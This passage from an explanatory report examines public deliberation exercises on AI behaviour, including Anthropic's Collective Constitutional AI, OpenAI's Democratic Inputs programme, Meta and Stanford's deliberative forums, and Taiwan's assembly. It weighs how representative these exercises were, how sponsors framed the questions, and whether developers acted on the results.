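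Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and that people found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test for social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, disability and religion. When asked about contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse.

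The comparison shows that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public chooses better principles than experts do, because the organisers decided how to select and word the statements, and different wording might have changed the result on bias.

Anthropic had not promised to use the public's constitution in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research. The public therefore had some influence, but Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to adopt.

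### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in May 2023 and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. It said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions. The teams worked on different problems, so the programme produced methods rather than one set of recommendations.

One team developed policies for how a chatbot should answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. About 1,500 Americans took part in online discussions, and AI tools helped turn their views into draft policies, which experts then revised. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final policies, as did at least 70% of every large demographic group, including both main political parties. The team estimated that the process could take two weeks and cost about $10,000. This estimate is a good answer to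 the objection that public consultation is too slow for AI, at least for rules about a chatbot's behaviour.

OpenAI also reported that public views sometimes changed from day to day, that teams struggled to reach people without good internet access, and that a single consensus could hide real differences. In January 2024 it said it would continue the work by forming a team to build public input into its models, but it did not commit to following the results.

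Meta commissioned Stanford to run deliberative polls about its AI products. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most thought that a chatbot could be human-like as long as users knew it was AI. In lawsuits over Character.AI, by contrast, parents argue that human mannerisms are themselves a dangerous design. However, the forum's participants were asked about a general principle, not how to design a product for a lonely 14-year-old. In a second forum in 2024, about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. Meta said that the results would inform its work, but it did not have to follow them.

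### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and where they did not, OpenAI changed some rules and declined to change others. Publishing the rejected changes was useful because outsiders could see where the company disagreed with participants. But the participants answered alone, so this was closer to an opinion survey than to deliberation.

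Stanford also organised a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. About 500 people from the United States and India took part in late 2025. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to choose questions that suit its product, although the companies still share an interest in selling agents.

Some local governments, like Snohomish County's, have held assemblies on how they should use AI themselves. Governments have also used AI to run consultations on other subjects. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how California used its online platform to gather views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

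Weinberg warns that automatic summaries can lose views that a consultation should protect. For example, if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a program may fold them into a general category such as "community impact." Participants are unlikely to notice. Weinberg suggests showing people how the program classified their comments and letting them object. This would also be sensible for Taiwan's system, since Tang says an AI program combined the groups' proposals on the same day.

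### How good is the evidence?

Random invitations do not guarantee a representative group. Fewer than 1% of the text messages in Taiwan produced a valid reply. About 88% of participants had at least a college education, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults. The organisers intended about 54% of participants to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but in the survey almost 93% were. They adjusted the results for age, sex and region, but not for education. An open invitation would probably have attracted an even less representative group, but the sample is still a poor guide to what people who rarely use computers think about online fraud.

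The sponsor's choice of questions is a bigger problem. The Taiwanese participants supported nearly everything the ministry asked about, perhaps because most of the proposals sounded desirable and the survey did not make people choose between them. A question about whether platforms should repay victims even if this made advertising more expensive would have been more informative. Sponsors reply that they ask about matters they can change and that independent experts check the briefing. Seven experts advised on the Taiwanese materials, which helps make the arguments fair but doesn't address the questions a sponsor leaves out.

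The ministry surveyed people only immediately after the discussion, so its results do not show whether their new views lasted. Its report also describes no comparison group, making it harder to separate the effects of deliberation from those of answering the same questions twice. There is better evidence from deliberative polls on subjects other than AI. In 2019 Stanford researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend and surveyed them again about a year later, when their voting intentions still differed from those of a comparison group. However, an afternoon online may have a weaker effect than several days of meeting in person.

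The last difficulty is getting anyone to act on the results. Weinberg describes a common complaint that citizens' recommendations receive an unclear response or none. Even an explicit promise may not lead to action. President Emmanuel Macron told France's climate convention that he would pass on its proposals "without filter," but he rejected three of them and his government weakened others. When the convention's members later graded how well the government had taken their proposals into account, the average was 3.3 out of 10.

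AI companies have promised less than Macron did. They usually reply that these methods are still experimental and that companies remain legally responsible for their products, so they cannot hand decisions to a panel. This is reasonable for a first trial but less convincing after several years, especially because a company could keep its legal responsibility and still promise to publish a reply to every recommendation. OpenAI's 2025 survey came closest to this.

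### Has anyone asked the public about a release?

No public deliberation appears to have asked participants whether a developer should release a particular model, or how dangerous a model must be before its weights are kept private. For the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Weinberg says, AI tools analysed responses from more than 100,000 people on subjects including frontier risks and safety frameworks. Weinberg does not say how those people were chosen or what they were asked, and the exercise as described did not set a danger limit for releases. Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked about 1,000 Americans which AI risks worried them most. Their answers could help a developer decide what to test for, but not which test results are acceptable.

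Taiwan's assembly came closest. It asked participants whether the government should require the suspension of AI systems that violate standards for reliable information, and 83.5% still agreed after the discussion. The US government used a similar power against Fable 5, but the participants wanted the suspension to follow a finding that the system had broken a standard. Almost 88% also wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet such standards. But the standards concerned false information, not weapons or hacking, and neither question addressed what to do about a model that fails after thousands of people have downloaded it.
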